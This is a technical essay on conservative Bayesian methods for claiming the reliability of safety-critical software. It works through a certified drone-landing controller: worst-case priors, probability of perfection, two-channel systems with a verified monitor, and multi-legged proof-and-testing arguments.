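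Testing then affects the two measures very differently. Ten thousand safe landings cut the expected collision probability from 0.01 to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, but raise the confidence in 10⁻⁵ only from 99% to 99.09%. A drone that collides once in 100,000 landings would complete 10,000 of them safely about 90% of the time, so the record hardly counts against it. To find how many landings a confidence of 99.9% needs, set the formula equal to 0.999 and solve for n:

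n ≈ ln(999/99) / (p − y) = 2.31 / (9 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 257,000

That is almost two and a half years at one landing every five minutes. Testing without the certificate would take about 691,000 landings to reach the same confidence in the classical sense. The number of landings needed with the certificate rises steeply as p approaches y. For a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁶, the drone needs 2.3 million. Confidence in 10⁻⁶ itself never rises above 99%, because the doubtful 1% could lie so close above 10⁻⁶ that no record could distinguish the two.

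The theorem of Zhao and colleagues also covers records that contain failures. If one of the drone's 257,000 landings had ended in a collision, the worst-case confidence in 10⁻⁵ would fall from 99.9% to 56% with a floor of 10⁻⁸, to 11% with a floor of 10⁻⁹, and to zero with no floor. A lower floor makes the collision less likely if the drone was good, so the collision becomes stronger evidence that the drone was bad. An assessor who wants to keep some confidence in a claim after a failure therefore has to rule out perfection in advance and state roughly how close to perfect the system could be.

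### Surviving the next landings

Someone deciding whether to let a fleet fly for another month may care less about the failure probability than about whether anything will go wrong that month. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini argue for claims about a period of future operation, such as a 90% probability that a fleet of cars will cause no accident in the next year. Regulators can use such a figure to authorise a year's operation, and insurers to set a premium.

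Salako and Muhammad solved the general problem in their 2025 paper. Their assessor may state probabilities for any number of ranges of the pfd, and the record may include failures. They first showed that one point per range is enough, as in the other proofs. They then worked out where the points go when the aim is to minimise the probability of surviving the next m runs. With no failures on record, a single location y* acts as an attractor. Each point sits as close to y* as its range allows: ranges below y* have their point at the top end, ranges above y* have it at the bottom end, and the range that contains y* has its point at y* exactly. If φ is the resulting worst-case probability of survival and n the number of past runs, then:

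φ = (1 − y*)ᵐ (m + n)/n

φ and y* depend on each other, so the solution is a fixed point, which a computer finds by starting with a guess and correcting it repeatedly. Past failures add a second location that repels the points instead of attracting them.

The drone's assessor has stated only one belief, so the worst-case prior has two points, with probability 0.99 at y and 0.01 at y*, which is approximately y + ln(1 + m/n)/m. For a single future landing (m = 1), y* is close to y + 1/n, the same point as for the expected failure probability. For longer periods y* is nearer to y, because even a drone with a low collision probability has more landings in which to collide. After 1,000 safe landings, the chance of at least one collision in the next 1,000 is at most 0.35%. The certified bound accounts for 0.10% and the doubt for 0.25%.

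The table gives the worst-case value of each measure for the drone.

| Safe landings so far | Expected collision probability | Confidence in 10⁻⁵ | Chance of a collision in the next 1,000 landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010001 | 99.00% | 1.10% |
| 100 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.00% | 0.82% |
| 1,000 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.01% | 0.35% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.09% | 0.14% |
| 257,000 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.90% | 0.10% |

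A hundred landings without a collision reduce the expected collision probability more than 250-fold, but they reduce the chance of a collision in the next 1,000 landings by only a quarter, because a short record provides little evidence about a period ten times as long.

### Conservative for one claim, optimistic for another

All three columns start from the same belief and the same record, but each has a different worst-case prior. After 1,000 safe landings, that prior places the doubtful 1% at a collision probability of about 0.001 when the claim is about the expected collision probability, just above 0.00001 when it is about confidence in 10⁻⁵, and about 0.0007 when it is about surviving the next 1,000 landings. Zhao and colleagues show that if an assessor saves effort by using one worst-case prior for every claim, the resulting errors are always optimistic. By definition, no other prior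 gives a more pessimistic answer for a claim than that claim's own worst case.

Using the prior that is worst for one measure to calculate another can cause large errors. Before testing, the prior that is worst for confidence in the 10⁻⁵ bound gives the drone an expected collision probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, when the true worst case is 0.01. The prior that is worst for the expected probability after 1,000 landings gives 99.6% confidence in the bound, when the assessor can justify only 99.01%. By 257,000 landings, this misuse gives 100% confidence, because the doubtful point has moved below 10⁻⁵ and no belief remains above the bound.

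Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that a prior that is pessimistic before testing can produce optimistic conclusions afterwards. The drone's pre-flight worst case is an example, because it puts 1% probability on certain collision. One safe landing rules out certain collision, so the claim drops to 10⁻⁶, although the correct worst case at that stage is about 0.0025.

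Using the claim for a single demand to work out the chance of surviving many is safer than reusing the prior behind it. Bishop and colleagues warn against this shortcut because the right method is to find the prior that is worst for survival. The shortcut still errs on the cautious side, since the average of (1 − p)ᵐ is never less than (1 − average p)ᵐ, but it can waste much of the evidence. After 1,000 safe landings, it gives a 4.6% chance of a collision in the next 10,000, while the proper worst case is 1.7%.

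Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright about software that fails during a test and is then fixed. It is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing than to restart the test with no credit for earlier successes, even though restarting looks stricter. Suppose the failure occurs during a test of 4,602 demands. With the uniform prior, keeping the record raises the required total to 9,229 demands. Restarting requires at most 9,204 demands in total, and only about half of 9,229 if the failure came early.

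The level of detail in the record also matters, because an assessor can reach a more favourable conclusion only because the record omits information. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can fail either by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Their assessor believes that the total failure probability has a floor, but sets no separate floor for each type of failure. As long as the monitor never fails, it makes no difference whether the log would record the type. After one failure of unknown type, enough further success restores the assessor's confidence, but if the log shows that the failure was a false alarm, no amount of success does. This is because the assessor's stated beliefs allow for the possibility that a good monitor never raises false alarms, in which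 case this monitor is not a good one.

Salako and Muhammad conclude that whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim, the observations, the stated beliefs and the statistical model. All the drone's figures assume that landings are independent and have a constant collision probability. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes this assumption.

### Whose belief is the worst-case prior?

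A sceptical reader may find these priors bizarre. No engineer thinks that the drone's collision probability must be either exactly 10⁻⁶ or exactly 0.001. Worse, the second value changes with every landing, whereas a prior should be fixed before the evidence arrives.

Salako and Muhammad answer in their 2026 paper that nobody is asked to hold such a prior. The assessor could have held it, given what they did say, and anyone who had held it would now be justified in their doubts. The point z moves because a different prior in the set becomes the worst as the record grows. At each stage the reported figure holds for every prior in the set, including the one the assessor would have given if pressed to specify a prior fully.

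Statisticians studied sets of priors long before CBI. In robust Bayesian analysis, they compute the highest and lowest answers that a set of priors allows, and a narrow gap means that the choice of prior matters little. The drone's result is not robust by that standard, because after 1,000 safe landings the expected collision probability could be anything from zero to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. A CBI assessor needs only the upper bound to be acceptable, because the lower bound doesn't affect the decision.

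Theories of imprecise probability treat the set of priors itself as the proper description of what someone believes. Salako and Muhammad suggest borrowing from these theories to let assessors state a range for each probability instead of a single number. An assessor who could say only that confidence in the certified bound lies between 98% and 99.5% would then use 98%, and the doubt's contribution to the expected collision probability would roughly double. They also describe CBI as a special case of Γ-maximin, a decision rule under which one chooses the action whose worst expected result over the set of priors is best. In CBI, the only two actions are accepting and rejecting the system.

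### Claims below the certified bound

However long the drone flies without a collision, CBI with this one stated belief never supports a collision probability below 10⁻⁶. The expected value approaches 10⁻⁶ from above, and the confidence in any bound below 10⁻⁶ stays at zero. Bishop and colleagues raised this objection to their own result. After a very long failure-free record, most experts would believe the probability was lower than that. The method places all their favourable belief at y only because they did not say how it was spread below y.

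Zhao and colleagues defend the limit as a strength. They argue that an assessor has no basis for claiming anything better than y without giving a reason to believe it, and that stating such a reason can produce a better result. Salako and Muhammad reply in the same way to the general complaint that CBI is too conservative, arguing that a disappointing answer shows which unfavourable possibilities the assessor's evidence does not exclude.

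The defence is logically sound, but the limit is a practical problem for large fleets. A thousand drones that each land 50 times a day would complete 46 million landings in about two and a half years. If none ended in a collision, a classical statistician with no certificate could claim 10⁻⁷ with 99% confidence. The CBI assessor would still be claiming 10⁻⁶, so by then the certificate would be limiting the claim. For a single drone or a small fleet, the limit hardly matters because such a record would take decades to collect.

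In the remedy that Bishop and colleagues describe, the assessor states a second belief at some point below y, and that point becomes the new limit. Suppose the drone's assessor is also 50% confident that the collision probability is at most 10⁻⁷, perhaps because simulations show that the true probability in the model is well below what the designers could prove. After 10,000 safe landings, the expected collision probability is at most about 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is below the certified bound. The 50% is hard to justify, however. Bishop and colleagues note that experts are poor at judging the extreme ends of a distribution. In addition, a plant model accurate enough to support 10⁻⁶ may not be accurate enough for 10⁻⁷. Bishop and colleagues thought that experts would find it easier to judge whether a simple, formally verified system might contain no faults, a belief that would let the claim keep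 falling towards zero.

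## Certificates that claim no failures at all

Some safety proofs contain no probabilities. For a drone landing, for example, engineers specify the possible starting positions and gusts, then prove that no combination of them leads to a collision. If the plant model is adequate, the drone never collides, so the certified bound y is zero. The assessor's confidence in the certificate is then a probability of perfection, the probability that the system has no faults of a given kind and so will never fail in that way.

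When y is zero, the earlier formula for the expected collision probability reduces to x/((1 − x)en), which falls toward zero as the number of safe landings grows. With 1% doubt and 10,000 safe landings, the expected probability is 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ for the certificate of 10⁻⁶.

### What perfection is relative to

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) chose the word "perfection" over "correctness" because engineers judge correctness against detailed requirements, which are often wrong. A perfect system in their sense never suffers a critical failure, however long it runs. It may still violate its specification in ways that don't matter for safety.

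*Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) defines perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment, so a drone controller that is perfect at a sheltered pad may not be perfect on a rooftop. Perfection also covers only design faults, so a motor can still fail on a drone with a perfect controller, and the assessor has to add the probability of that separately.

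As with any certificate, the assessor has to allow for the possibility that the plant model is inadequate, the proof is flawed, or the controller on board differs from the one in the proof.

### Why perfection may be easier to judge

Bishop and colleagues thought it easier to judge that a simple, verified system may contain no faults than to judge that a system too complex to be fault-free still has an extremely small pfd. An expert can inspect the evidence for the first judgement, but the second requires a feel for the difference between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸, which nobody gets from experience.

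The numbers are also more manageable. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a probability of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ is credible for thoroughly verified software, though they admit that nobody has experience in assessing such a probability. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues have since begun to supply some evidence from the operating records of earlier, similar systems, in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (2018).

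A probability of perfection is most useful over long periods, because a perfect system never fails, no matter how many times it runs. If the drone's controller is perfect with probability 0.99, the chance that a design fault ever causes a collision is at most 1%, however large the fleet. A certified bound of 10⁻⁶ per landing is much weaker over long periods. A thousand drones would make 46 million landings in two and a half years, and the bound allows for 46 collisions in that time.

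### A prior with some belief at zero

An assessor may be unwilling to put all the favourable belief at zero. Bishop and colleagues therefore split the prior into three parts: probability α on a pfd of exactly zero, 1 − x − α on a pfd above zero but no greater than y, and the doubt x on a pfd above y. The total belief in a pfd of y or better is still 1 − x, as in the two-point prior.

Before testing, the worst case has the middle part at y and the doubt at certain failure, which gives a claim of x + y − xy − αy. Belief in perfection barely helps at this stage, because the doubt still dominates. After n failure-free runs the doubt moves to a less extreme point z, chosen to make the claim as large as possible, and the claim becomes:

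P(failure on next run) = [y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x − α) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x − α) + (1 − z)ⁿx + α]

The α in the denominator has no factor that shrinks with n, because a perfect system is certain to produce a failure-free record. Every other term shrinks, so the claim can fall below y. Bishop and colleagues calculated examples for an assessor who is 99% confident in a pfd of 0.0005:

| Prior belief in perfection (α) | Claim before testing | Claim after 50 runs | Claim after 1,000 runs | Belief in perfection after 1,000 runs |
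|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010495 | 0.000573 | 0.000504 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.010445 | 0.000521 | 0.000423 | 0.155 |
| 0.5 | 0.010245 | 0.000318 | 0.000189 | 0.623 |
| 0.9 | 0.010045 | 0.000118 | 0.000032 | 0.937 |

A thousand runs support a claim about 16 times better than the assessor's starting value of 0.0005 when α is 0.9, but only about 15% better when α is 0.1.

Suppose the delivery drone has both kinds of certificate: the bound of 10⁻⁶, which the assessor believes with probability 0.99, and a proof that no modelled gust causes a collision, which the assessor believes holds in reality with probability 0.5. After 10,000 safe landings the claim is 8.6 × 10⁻⁷, and after a million it is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷.

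For much longer records the formula becomes too optimistic. It keeps the middle part of the belief at y, but 46 million safe landings would all but rule out a drone that collides once in a million. The formula then gives a claim of about 10⁻²⁶, which nobody should believe. The unfavourable place for that belief is now far below y, where a drone could still have produced the record. A safer bound follows from the fact that p(1 − p)ⁿ is never more than 1/(en):

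P(failure on next run) ≤ (1 − α)/(αen)

This gives 8 × 10⁻⁹ for the fleet. The claim still tends to zero, but only in proportion to 1/n. All entries in the table come from records short enough for the original formula to hold.

### Can operation prove perfection?

Bishop and colleagues conclude that belief in perfection tends to 1 as failure-free runs accumulate, however small it was at first. This holds for any single prior that puts some belief at a pfd of zero. However, their last column uses the prior that is worst for the expected failure probability, and a different prior is worst for belief in perfection. That prior puts the middle part of the belief at a pfd so close to zero that no feasible record could distinguish it from perfection.

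Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, acknowledge that worst-case confidence in perfection does not grow even with an infinite number of successful tests. Strictly, it can grow a little, because the tests rule out the doubtful part x. For the assessor with α at 0.5, belief in perfection can rise to at most 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505, so the table's 0.623 is not conservative.

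This hardly matters for a single controller, because an almost perfect drone is as good as a perfect one. It matters more when the probability of perfection itself is used in another calculation.

### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

Littlewood and Rushby use it this way for systems with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. The idea came from the Sizewell B reactor, whose main protection software had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was free of faults. The hard-wired backup was simple enough that its designers might have claimed it was.

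Let channel A be the complex one, with pfd pA, and let pB be the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Hence:

P(system fails) = P(A fails and B is imperfect) × P(B fails, given that A fails and B is imperfect)

Nobody knows the last factor, so Littlewood and Rushby set it to 1. An imperfect B, in other words, fails every time A does. What remains is the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design, and it has no influence on whether the next randomly chosen demand defeats A. Once pA and pB are known, the two events are therefore independent:

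P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities would not be safe, because both channels may fail on the same demands. Suppose one demand in a thousand is hard, and both channels fail on every hard demand and on no others. Each channel has a pfd of 10⁻³, and so does the system, but multiplying would give 10⁻⁶. Experiments have repeatedly shown that separately written programs cannot be assumed to fail independently. The product of pA and pB avoids this problem because it already allows an imperfect B to fail on every demand on which A fails.

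pB is a fact about the world only if we define it as the proportion of faulty programs among all those the same team could have written for this task with the same methods. An assessor can only estimate this proportion.

### A neural controller with a verified monitor

The drone's neural controller can be channel A, and channel B can be a monitor, a short, formally verified program that makes the drone climb away from a dangerous approach. After 1,000 safe landings without the monitor, the assessor's claim for the controller is 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. If the monitor has a one in a thousand chance of being imperfect, multiplying the two numbers gives 4.7 × 10⁻⁹.

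The two channels share some parts, such as the motors and the battery. Littlewood and Rushby add a term M₁ for failures of these shared parts, which make both channels fail at once. If M₁ is 10⁻⁷ per landing, the collision probability is about 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, nearly all of it from the shared parts, so improving the monitor's proof would barely reduce it.

An incident on an Airbus A340 flying to London in February 2005 is an example of how shared faults arise. Two engines stopped for lack of fuel while other tanks held plenty, because the fuel computer in charge could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer did not use its readings unless both fuel computers had failed. The same mistaken assumption about what counted as a healthy computer had disabled both the control and the warning.

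A monitor also brings a new risk, because it can intervene when nothing is wrong. Its probability of imperfection in this respect is a separate number, since a monitor that never misses a danger may still raise false alarms. The probability of an unneeded climb-away is at most:

M₂ + (false-alarm probability if the monitor is imperfect) × (probability that it is imperfect in this respect)

M₂ covers false alarms caused by shared parts. For example, if a shared position receiver causes one unneeded climb-away in 10,000 landings and the other two numbers are both 10⁻³, the total is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ per landing.

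Whether the monitor is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unneeded climb-away does. If it does a thousandth of the harm of a collision, the total risk with the monitor is equivalent to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per landing, about 23 times lower than without it. If it does more than about 1/22 of the harm of a collision, perhaps because climbing drones often meet others coming down, the monitor makes the operation more dangerous.

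In 1997, a false alarm blanked the main flight displays of American Airlines Flight 903 while the Airbus A300 was stalling and rolling violently. A monitor had classified the extreme roll rates as faulty data and triggered a reset. The monitor worked as designed, but its designers had assumed that a real aircraft would not roll at more than 40 degrees per second. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong measure for choosing what to monitor, because a warning sign can be reliable on one occasion and misleading on the next. The assessor therefore has to estimate how often the sign is misleading.

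### When the two estimates are wrong together

The product rule holds for the true values of pA and pB, but the assessor knows neither. The claim is therefore the average of pA × pB over the assessor's beliefs, which equals the product of the two averages only if the beliefs are independent. They often aren't independent. For example, learning that the wind data came from the wrong site should make an assessor less confident in both the controller and the monitor.

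Suppose there is a 1% chance that the wind data are wrong. If they are wrong, pA is 10⁻³ and pB is 0.1. If they are right, pA is 10⁻⁶ and pB is 10⁻³. The averages are 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.002, and their product is 2.2 × 10⁻⁸. The correct average of pA × pB is 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, about 46 times higher, because nearly all the risk comes from the case in which the data are wrong and pA and pB are both high.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by reserving a probability C for faults that affect both channels, and assuming that the system always fails if any exist. They argue that the assessor's remaining beliefs about the two channels can be treated as independent. The claim is then roughly C + pA × pB, where pA and pB are the assessor's averages for the channels. With C at 10⁻⁵, pA at 10⁻³ and pB at 10⁻², the claim is 2 × 10⁻⁵. They chose 10⁻⁵ for C because British nuclear assessors accept no lower figure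 for common-cause faults. With that value, no improvement in either channel can bring the claim below 10⁻⁵, which is already worse than the drone's claim without a monitor.

In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) ask the assessor for separate beliefs about pA and pB and assume the worst about how those beliefs are connected. If the assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that pB is below 10⁻², they can be at least 90% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁷. The product of pA and pB can exceed 10⁻⁷, the product of the two limits, only if at least one of them exceeds its limit, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the two doubts, 5% + 5%.

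The same beliefs give a dismal expected failure probability of about 0.05. In the worst case both 5% doubts come true together, and then A always fails and B is certainly imperfect. Littlewood and Povyakalo show how much further beliefs help:

- If the assessor is certain that pA is below 10⁻³ and pB below 0.1, the expected failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵.
- If the assessor is instead certain that the average of each number is no higher than its 95% limit, the figure is 2 × 10⁻⁶.

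Certainty is a lot to ask, and a proof that depends on a plant model cannot provide it.

They also examine assessors' habit of multiplying deliberately pessimistic figures to make up for any dependence. This is safe if each figure exceeds the assessor's average by at least one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the beliefs are spread. In the wind data example, it gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, just above the correct 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. However, the assessor needs to know the standard deviations, which in this example are several times larger than the averages.

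### Trouble with the assumption about channel B

Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, objects to the assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. This assumption implies that B is either perfect or no better than A. Few engineers would believe this about a simple monitor with one obscure fault.

Assuming that an imperfect monitor always fails when the controller does is cautious before testing but can be much too optimistic afterwards. If the controller strays and the monitor saves the drone even once, the assumption implies that the monitor is perfect. Popov shows that this conclusion follows mathematically. An assessor who wants to learn from rescues therefore needs a less extreme assumption about how an imperfect monitor behaves.

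Popov also warns against recording only whether the whole system succeeded. If the monitor misses a staged danger in a trial but the controller lands safely, the system has succeeded, but the monitor is certainly not perfect, so the product bound no longer applies. Someone who had only a log of collisions would not know this.

### Almost perfect

Zhao and colleagues (2017) replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a pfd no greater than a bound ε small enough that the system will probably never fail in its lifetime. A reactor protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years. For a 99% chance of handling all 100 without failure, ε should be about 10⁻⁴.

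If pB is now the probability that channel B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes:

P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB

The first term allows for the rare failures of a quasi-perfect B, and the second is the old product. Accepting the extra term lets the assessor learn from testing, because a long enough record distinguishes a pfd below ε from one well above it. The assessor still has to put some belief at exactly zero. Otherwise, all the favourable belief could be at ε and the rest just above it, and no test could separate the two.

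Zhao and colleagues compare the two methods with pA at 10⁻⁴ and ε at 10⁻⁶. They based one of their starting beliefs loosely on an experiment in which 6 of 27 programs written for the same task never failed in extensive testing, which suggests a probability of perfection of about 0.22. After ten million failure-free tests, the perfection method gives a system pfd of 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ and the quasi-perfection method gives 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, both with at least 85% confidence. With a starting belief of 0.9 and only 100,000 tests, the perfection method gives a slightly lower figure, 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ against 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. Both results are conservative, so the assessor may use whichever is lower.

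Quasi-perfection tends to give the better figure once the number of tests exceeds 1/ε. For the reactor that means about 10,000 tests, which is feasible. For a drone fleet expected to make 46 million landings, a 99% chance of no failure requires an ε of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which means more than 4.6 billion tests.

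## Multi-legged arguments: adding a second line of evidence

The drone's assessor has relied on two kinds of evidence, a certificate and a record of safe landings. The calculations allowed for doubt about the certificate but not about the record. They assumed that no collision had been overlooked and that the test landings were like ordinary ones. Safety engineers call a line of evidence and its assumptions an argument leg, and a combination of legs a multi-legged argument. They hope that if one leg has a hidden flaw, the other will still support the claim.

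*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives several examples of multi-legged arguments. In UK Defence Standard 00-55, for safety-critical software in defence equipment, one leg is a logical proof and the other is a claim based on statistical testing. For the protection software at the Sizewell B reactor, one leg was based on the process that produced the software and the other on a direct evaluation of the finished product. Civil aviation rules for air traffic software combine an extensive leg with a simpler one that compensates for weaknesses in the first. Sometimes both legs use the same evidence and differ only in which team analyses it.

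A different team may still make the same mistake. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite Henrion and Fischhoff's 1986 study of physical constants. Physicists around the world checked one another's measurements of quantities such as the speed of light, yet for more than a century they overestimated the accuracy of their results.

### What the second leg adds

Bloomfield and Littlewood first presented their formal treatment in 2003. They begin with a testing leg, a record of about 4,600 failure-free demands, which supports a pfd below 10⁻³ with 99% confidence if the assumptions behind the testing hold. If the assessor is only 99% sure of those assumptions, and treats the claim as false whenever they are false, the doubt about the claim is about 2%, and further testing cannot bring it below 1%.

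A proof leg can get past that limit. The proof shows that the program implements its formal specification, so the program has no faults as long as the specification captures what the engineers wanted. With both legs in place, the claim can be false only if the specification is wrong. Even then the test results still count, unless the testing leg's assumptions are false too, and in that case Bloomfield and Littlewood again suppose the worst. Hence:

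doubt ≤ d × P(only the proof's assumptions are false) + P(both legs' assumptions are false)

Here d is the statistical doubt that remains after testing when the testing assumptions hold. Suppose d is 0.1 and each leg has a 0.1 chance of resting on false assumptions. Testing alone then gives 81% confidence, and the proof alone gives 90%. Together they give 98.1% if the two sets of assumptions are independent. If the assumptions always fail together, the two legs give 90%, the same as the proof alone.

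Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the legs' assumptions will be independent. An assessor who learned that the tests did not represent real use would suspect that the team had misunderstood other things, perhaps including the requirements behind the specification. They also consider the opposite possibility, that engineers could choose the legs so that each is sound where the other is weak. They expect this to have a drawback, because an argument that assumes less usually needs more evidence.

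The legs are also dependent because evidence from one can undermine the other. If the program fails once in testing, the proof that it has no faults no longer supports the claim, which then depends on testing alone. After that failure, the claim requires 6,635 failure-free demands instead of about 4,600. A collision would not disprove the drone's certificate, which allows for one collision in a million landings. But it would be strong evidence against the certificate, because a drone that meets its bound has less than a 0.5% chance of colliding during 4,600 landings.

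### Two 90% legs

If two legs each give 90% confidence in the same claim, it is tempting to multiply the two 10% doubts and announce 99%. Suppose, however, that there is some chance of a single flaw that would defeat both legs, and that apart from this flaw they are independent. Each leg by itself still gives 90%. The combined confidence falls quickly as the shared flaw becomes more likely:

| Chance of a shared flaw | Doubt with both legs | Confidence with both legs |
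|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 90.0% |

A 1% chance of a shared flaw nearly doubles the doubt. Strengthening the separate parts of the legs cannot reduce the doubt below the chance of the shared flaw, so beyond a certain point engineers' time is better spent looking for assumptions the legs have in common.

Multiplying the doubts can also count the assessor's prior belief twice. Suppose the assessor was 80% confident before seeing either leg, and each leg alone would raise that to 90%. By Bayes' rule, each leg multiplies the odds on the claim by 2.25. Two such legs, if otherwise independent, raise the odds from 4 to 1 to about 20 to 1, which is about 95% confidence rather than the 99% obtained by multiplying the doubts.

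### A network for proof and testing

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, examined the combination of proof and testing in more detail. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show which quantities directly affect which others. Each quantity has a table or formula that gives its probabilities for every combination of the quantities that affect it. Their network has six:

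| Quantity | Possible values | What affects it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | correct or incorrect | nothing else in the network |
| True pfd | anything from 0 to 1 | specification |
| Oracle | correct or incorrect | specification |
| Verification result | pass or fail | specification, true pfd |
| Test result | no failures or some failures | oracle, true pfd |
| Acceptance of the claim | accepted or rejected | verification result, test result |

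The two legs are linked through the true pfd, because a good program tends to do well in both. They are also linked through the specification, because a mistake there can lead programmers to write a worse program and can also lead testers to count wrong behaviour as right.

The missing arrows are assumptions too. Once the assessor knows whether the specification is correct, learning about the oracle reveals nothing more about the pfd. And if the assessor knew both the exact pfd and whether the specification was correct, the verification result would not help to predict the test result. The assessor would need the exact pfd, not just the knowledge that it is above 10⁻³, because a program that fails on half of all demands and one that fails on one in 900 have very different chances of passing the tests.

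Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that any program passes verification against an incorrect specification and that an incorrect oracle never reports a failure. They study the case in which the program passes verification and the tests show no failures. In some safety-critical industries, this is the only result that would allow a system into service. They note that in the British nuclear industry, a failure in testing would be unacceptable regardless of the statistics.

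In their most encouraging example, the claim is a pfd below 10⁻³ and the program has passed 4,602 tests. The assessor's beliefs are as follows:

- The specification and the oracle are both correct with probability 0.25, and both incorrect with probability 0.10. Only the specification is correct with probability 0.40, and only the oracle with probability 0.25.
- The program is perfect with probability 0.5 if the specification is correct and 0.4 if it is not. An imperfect program has an average pfd of 0.001, spread according to a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 999.
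- Against a correct specification, a perfect program fails verification with probability 0.01 and an imperfect one passes with probability 0.04.

These beliefs imply a doubt of about 0.20 before any evidence. Either leg alone reduces it to 0.12, and both together reduce it to 0.045.

The size of this benefit depends on the assessor's odd belief that the oracle is more likely to be correct when the specification is wrong (71%) than when it is right (38%). Littlewood and Wright report a covariance of 0.075 between the two, which would mean that errors in the specification and the oracle tend to occur together, but the probabilities they print give a covariance of −0.075. If the covariance is zero and everything else stays the same, their formula gives a doubt of 0.07 with both legs. At +0.075 it gives 0.09, so the second leg removes only about a quarter of the doubt.

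Another of their examples does have a positive association. The specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being correct, and there is a 70% chance that both are. Verification alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, testing alone 0.074, and both together 0.062, so verification adds little to testing.

The most important number is the probability that the oracle is wrong when the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright show this with an example in which an assessor is 80% sure of the specification and trusts the verification process completely. The assessor's doubt with both legs is 0.00022 if the oracle is never wrong when the specification is wrong, and 0.098, more than 400 times as high, if it always is.

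### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found that a leg that raises confidence by itself can lower it when added to another leg. In their example, the assessor starts 80% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻³. A successful verification alone raises this to 96.6%, and 10,006 failure-free tests alone raise it to 99.96%. The two together give only 96.7%, so adding the verification to the tests makes the doubt nearly 90 times larger.

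This happens because the assessor expects the program to fail verification. The assessor gives the program only about a 1% chance of being perfect and believes that verification against a correct specification would almost certainly expose an imperfect program. Any program would pass against an incorrect specification. A pass is therefore about 118 times more likely if the specification is wrong, and it raises the assessor's doubt about the specification from 0.03% to nearly 4%. The assessor also believes that a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, so the clean test record also loses most of its value.

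When the verification is the only evidence, it helps because a 4% doubt about the specification is lower than the initial 20% doubt about the program. For someone whose doubt had already fallen to 0.04%, a 4% doubt would be an increase.

Testing can also lower confidence. In another example, 17,921 failure-free tests reduce it from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a long run without failures suggests that the oracle is missing them. Littlewood and Wright found no case in which adding tests to a verification lowered confidence, though in one case the tests raised it only from 67.018% to 67.025%.

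Littlewood and Wright admit that real experts may not hold beliefs like these. The near-certainty about the specification is implausible, and the rule that every program passes against a wrong specification probably exaggerates the effect. The examples are still a warning against entering numbers into network software and trusting the output. Littlewood and Wright found these cases by working out the formulas, and they think people who only run the software would be unlikely to notice them.

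### A certified controller and its simulator

Littlewood and Wright wrote about programs and specifications, so their results apply to a certified controller only by analogy. The plant model corresponds to the specification, and the certificate to a successful verification. A bad controller can be certified if the plant model is wrong, much as a bad program can pass verification against a wrong specification. The analogy is inexact because a controller must still work on the wrong model to be certified, whereas in their network any program passes if the specification is wrong.

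The value of the testing leg depends on where the tests take place. Suppose the engineers fly the drone's controller in a simulator built on the same plant model as the proof. If that model has no rooftop gusts, the simulated landings have none either. A controller that meets its certified bound of 10⁻⁶ has a 99% chance of completing 10,000 simulated landings safely whether or not the model resembles the real world, so a clean record in the simulator is no evidence that it does. Simulation can still expose a mistake in the proof, or a difference between the controller in the proof and the one on the drone.

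Suppose the claim is a collision probability below 10⁻³, the drone makes 4,602 safe landings, and the assessor has a 1% doubt about the plant model and a 1% doubt about the assumptions behind the tests. If the landings are real and the two doubts are independent, Bloomfield and Littlewood's formula gives a doubt about the claim of about 0.02%. If the landings are simulated in the plant model, the test leg fails whenever the certificate does, so the doubt stays at 1%, fifty times higher.

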